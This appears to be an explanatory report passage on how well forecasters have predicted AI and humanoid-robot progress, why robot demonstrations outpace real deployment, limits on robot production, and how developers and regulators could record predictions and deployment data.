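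Another forecast date moved further than a quiet year would explain. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a humanoid robot be created* (2023) predict when the public will judge a humanoid robot indistinguishable from a person. The median was February 2050 in December 2024, but nine months later the forecast was August 2056. Only about 65 people had answered, so a few of them changing their minds could have caused the shift.

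Repeated errors in the same direction are better evidence of bias than a single error. A well-calibrated median forecast is equally likely to be too early or too late, so ten independent ones would all be too early only about once in 1,000 times. But forecasts often go wrong for the same reason. If ten people underestimate progress on ten benchmarks because they all underestimated one new training method, they have made one mistake. The 18 failed forecasts about self-driving cars call for the same caution, because the forecasters were all watching the same technology.

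### How well forecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called LEAP. Its panel has more than 330 experts, such as computer scientists and economists, and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. In spring 2026, the institute asked them about METR's time horizon, which measures the software tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person.

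The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that when the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours, almost the level forecast for December. The institute had also concluded from an earlier survey, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that the median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

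Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, have moved earlier too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that they shifted over five years from around mid-century towards the near term. Between two large surveys a year apart, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Years of revisions in one direction suggest bias, although the unexpected success of language models may have caused most of them.

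AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025, instead overestimated the pace of progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the group behind the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a pace of 75%, but nearly half of them concern computing power.

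A detailed scenario is also likely to be wrong somewhere, because every detail adds a chance of error. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team accepted this in exchange for specific hypotheses. But he also said the overall timeline was close to the lead author's median when they started writing, so it is fair to count the slower pace as a forecasting error.

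Other forecasters also overestimated 2025 benchmark scores. Respondents to one survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence registered predictions in December 2024 and later judged them somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* advised forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response to the overestimates.

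Forecasters were thus too optimistic about some benchmarks in 2025 and too cautious about METR's measure in 2026. Errors that change direction suggest unpredictability more than a fixed bias. The errors about money are more consistent. The same survey's respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half, and State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* says its forecast was right about the product but wrong about the capital. Investors put roughly $3 billion into humanoid robots in 2025.

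### Forecasts about robots

The best-known expert forecasts don't cover robots. The median expert in LEAP gives 2050 as the date for AGI, if it arrives this century. But LEAP's definition of AGI includes only jobs that are mainly non-physical, so an AI could meet it without being able to pick up a cup. Forecasts about robots mostly come from much smaller groups of volunteers.

| What the question asks | Median or probability | Forecasters | Source and date |
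|---|---|---|---|
| When someone will develop a reliable, general household robot | August 2032 | 53 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| When robots on the market will be able to build a personal computer unaided | August 2030 | 19 | Metaculus, June 2026 |
| When US consumers will be able to get Tesla's humanoid | May 2029 | 161 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| How many humanoids companies will have sold for domestic tasks before 2031 | 3.47 million | 23 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
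| Whether a general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video will cost under $20,000 before 2030 | 74% | 112 | Metaculus, July 2026 |

These dates are very uncertain. For the household robot, forecasters gave a 25% chance that it would exist by April 2029 and a 25% chance that it would still not exist in June 2038. Interpolating between their answers gives about a 30% chance that it will exist before 2030. Traders in *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a prediction market on nearly the same question, put the chance at 49% in December 2025, down from 67% that January.

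While that forecast fell, the one about a robot under $20,000 rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. The wording may explain some of the difference. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a humanoid for $13,500, so the question depends mainly on what counts as learning a task from video. A robot could qualify without being reliable enough to work unsupervised in a kitchen.

Individual analysts disagree at least as widely. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast of 3 billion humanoids by 2060. A comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* quotes Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley, who is usually optimistic about robots, as saying a general-purpose household humanoid should take about another decade. The same comment cites experts surveyed in 2020 and 2021 who thought 47% of the time spent washing dishes could be automated within ten years, a figure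 that seems hard to check.

Even specialists can misjudge which skills are difficult. A roboticist writing in IEEE Spectrum set "Humanoid Olympic" events, such as using a key, to push robots beyond laundry folding. He argued that general-purpose robots would need new techniques. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, robots beat the test within months. He was surprised by how well they could judge force from camera images alone, for example by watching a knife press into bread. Judging force is one of the skills Brooks thought robots would not learn from the data companies were collecting.

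### Why demonstrations jump while deployment lags

The robots that did the Olympic events were still far from reliable. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, puts Physical Intelligence's average success rate on the events at around 52%. The company's robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key, and the company did not show it opening other locks.

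A success rate like this can come from quite reliable steps. If a job has 20 steps and the robot succeeds at each 97% of the time, it finishes the job about 54% of the time (0.97^20). To finish 95% of the time, it would have to cut its failure rate per step from 3% to about 0.26%.

| Success on each step | Whole job completed | Average attempts for one good video | Failures in 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
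| 80% | 1.2% | 87 | 99 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 | 88 |
| 97% | 54% | 2 | 46 |
| 99.74% | 95% | 1 | 5 |

A company needs only one success to make a video. When the success rate on each step of a 20-step job rises from 80% to 97%, the job goes from nearly impossible to easy to film, and the public sees a sudden advance. A further rise to 99.74% hardly changes the video, but it cuts failures from 46 to 5 in every 100 jobs, which determines whether anyone will buy the robot. These figures apply only if the steps are independent and the robot can't recover from a mistake.

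Rivière and Denain rated how close robots were to real-world use for 14 tasks as of February 2026. Only two tasks had reached what they call production deployment: picking up varied items in warehouses, where roboticists told them reliability was above 99%, and inspecting things underwater. Food delivery and carrying people around buildings were at the pilot stage. The other ten, including every household task, were still in the laboratory. The ratings came before π0.7 and Astra, so some may be out of date, but neither model has been shown to do housework reliably.

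Laundry shows how much the rating depends on the exact task. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. The company's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time on T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of the time on harder items such as jeans. Towels are all roughly the same shape, so a laundry can use a robot that folds nothing else, whereas a household would expect a robot to fold whatever was in the basket.

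Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle to wider use is transfer to new objects and places. They think speed matters less, because a slow robot can work for 20 hours a day or while its owner is out. Robots that only have to move around are ahead because small errors rarely affect the result. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but it can't be that far off when it reaches for a glass.

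### What software can't change overnight

In a single night, a company can send a better AI model to every robot it has sold, but it can't build a million new robots that quickly. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. Converting an existing car plant in the United States could take six to ten months.

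Gearboxes are the tightest constraint on humanoid production. A gearbox, or reducer, slows a motor's spin and increases its force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid design that Denain and Rivière used needs six planetary reducers and four of another type. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million of the other type a year, so either would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any.

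If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They leave out robots that help build other robots, which could speed up production later. Without a surge in demand, they expect production of about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. If it then doubled every nine months, companies would have made roughly 3.4 million humanoids of all kinds by the end of 2030, and many of those would go to factories and laboratories. The Metaculus forecast of 3.47 million household sales before 2031 therefore looks high.

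A new skill could spread much faster through existing machines. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and Amazon alone has more than a million robots, although most have little autonomy. If a general model could control ordinary arms well, their owners could start using it long before humanoids were common. Many owners would still have to add cameras and change their safety arrangements.

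Cost will slow adoption too. Figure's humanoid costs about $130,000, while Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with over 90% reliability would find a large market at around $20,000. Safety rules also take time to change. The roboticist who set the Olympic events says a humanoid uses a dangerous amount of energy just to keep its balance. He expects manufacturers to try to make humanoids so valuable that society creates a new safety category for them. He prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base, which could be safe much sooner.

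Some problems appear only after robots have worked in public for a long time. According to The Robot Report (2026), Waymo recalled 1,212 taxis in May 2025 because they might hit chains, gates and other barriers, and issued another recall in December after its cars illegally passed school buses. Brooks argues that making something work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers. A better model might lead to fewer such problems, but a company can confirm that only by running its robots for many hours.

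### Ways to forecast robots

No single method works for both what robots can do and how many people use them.

Extending a trend works best over short periods in which little else changes. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, and if that continued, it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière call this figure highly speculative, because production has grown from almost nothing and few buyers put the robots to productive use. Trends in ability can instead produce forecasts that are too low. The trend in Anthropic's robot tests, for example, pointed to far lower scores than Astra's.

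Scaling curves help developers who have already chosen a task decide how much more data to collect. They can't predict a result like Astra's, which came from outside robotics, and many predict movement error instead of success rates.

Experts can consider factors that no curve includes, such as a coming safety rule or a shortage of parts. But their answers vary so much that a reader can easily find one to support any view. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A panel's median is therefore more useful when reported with the range of answers and the reasons behind them.

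The cheapest improvement would be to test every new general model on robots as soon as it comes out. Researchers could run each model on a fixed set of simulated tasks, using both a standard harness and the best one available. The standard harness would make the results comparable over time, and the best one would reduce the risk of mistaking poor software for a weak model. Researchers should also score partial steps, such as reaching and grasping, as Anthropic did. At the $12.53 per attempt that Wang and colleagues paid for their best harness, 100 attempts would cost about $1,250. At Astra's speed, 100 real-world tasks would take about 11 hours.

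These tests measure what a model can already do, so they would give no warning of the next jump in ability. But building factories, getting safety approval and testing in the field take months or years, so the tests could give useful warning of what may reach warehouses and homes. For forecasting deployment, records of how robots perform at work are more useful than benchmark scores. State of AI recommends watching whether customers renew their contracts, how heavily they use the robots and how often a person has to step in. Brooks also expects human intervention to be the key measure for self-driving cars.

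### What to record in advance

Developers could make future surprises much easier to judge by writing down their expectations. Before training a model or first testing it on a robot, a company could record:

- the tasks, the robot, the harness, the number of attempts and what counts as success
- a probability for each task, or a median success rate with a range
- what it expects to see at intermediate stages, such as after half of the training

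Intermediate predictions matter because a forecast about a distant date can't help anyone until that date arrives. Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI could exist by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but puts the chance of powerful AI by then at about 6%. It also asks for more precise definitions and for predictions about what should happen before then.

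Forecasting questions need careful wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes that the institute misinterpreted one of its own questions. It had asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of progress, which differs from asking how likely fast progress is. Someone might be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 20% of the panel to call it fast. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

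Regulators could collect data that individual companies won't. They could require makers of robots that work near the public to report how many are in use, how many hours they run, how often people intervene and how often someone gets hurt. They could also pay an independent laboratory to test new models.

Companies can reasonably object that careful forecasts take up researchers' time and that publishing them could reveal plans to competitors. A company could deal with the second problem by giving its predictions to an outside body to release after the test, but making them would still take time.

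Gaming is harder to prevent. A company could forecast low so that its results look like a breakthrough, or make dozens of predictions and publish only the good ones. The Brier score, which penalizes forecasts by their squared error, can remove some of the incentive because an honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty. Someone who believes a robot has a 20% chance of succeeding expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 20%, compared with about 0.18 for saying 5% and 0.25 for saying 50%. But a company trying to raise money may gain far more from an exciting story than it loses from a worse score.

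A company can also influence the outcome it is forecasting. Better instructions alone greatly improved Physical Intelligence's air-fryer results, so a developer could make almost any forecast come true by choosing when to stop improving the instructions. To prevent this, an outside laboratory would have to run the tests, with the same safeguards as a test of π0.7. The laboratory could check a few tasks at modest cost, but it would miss any ability that nobody thought to test.
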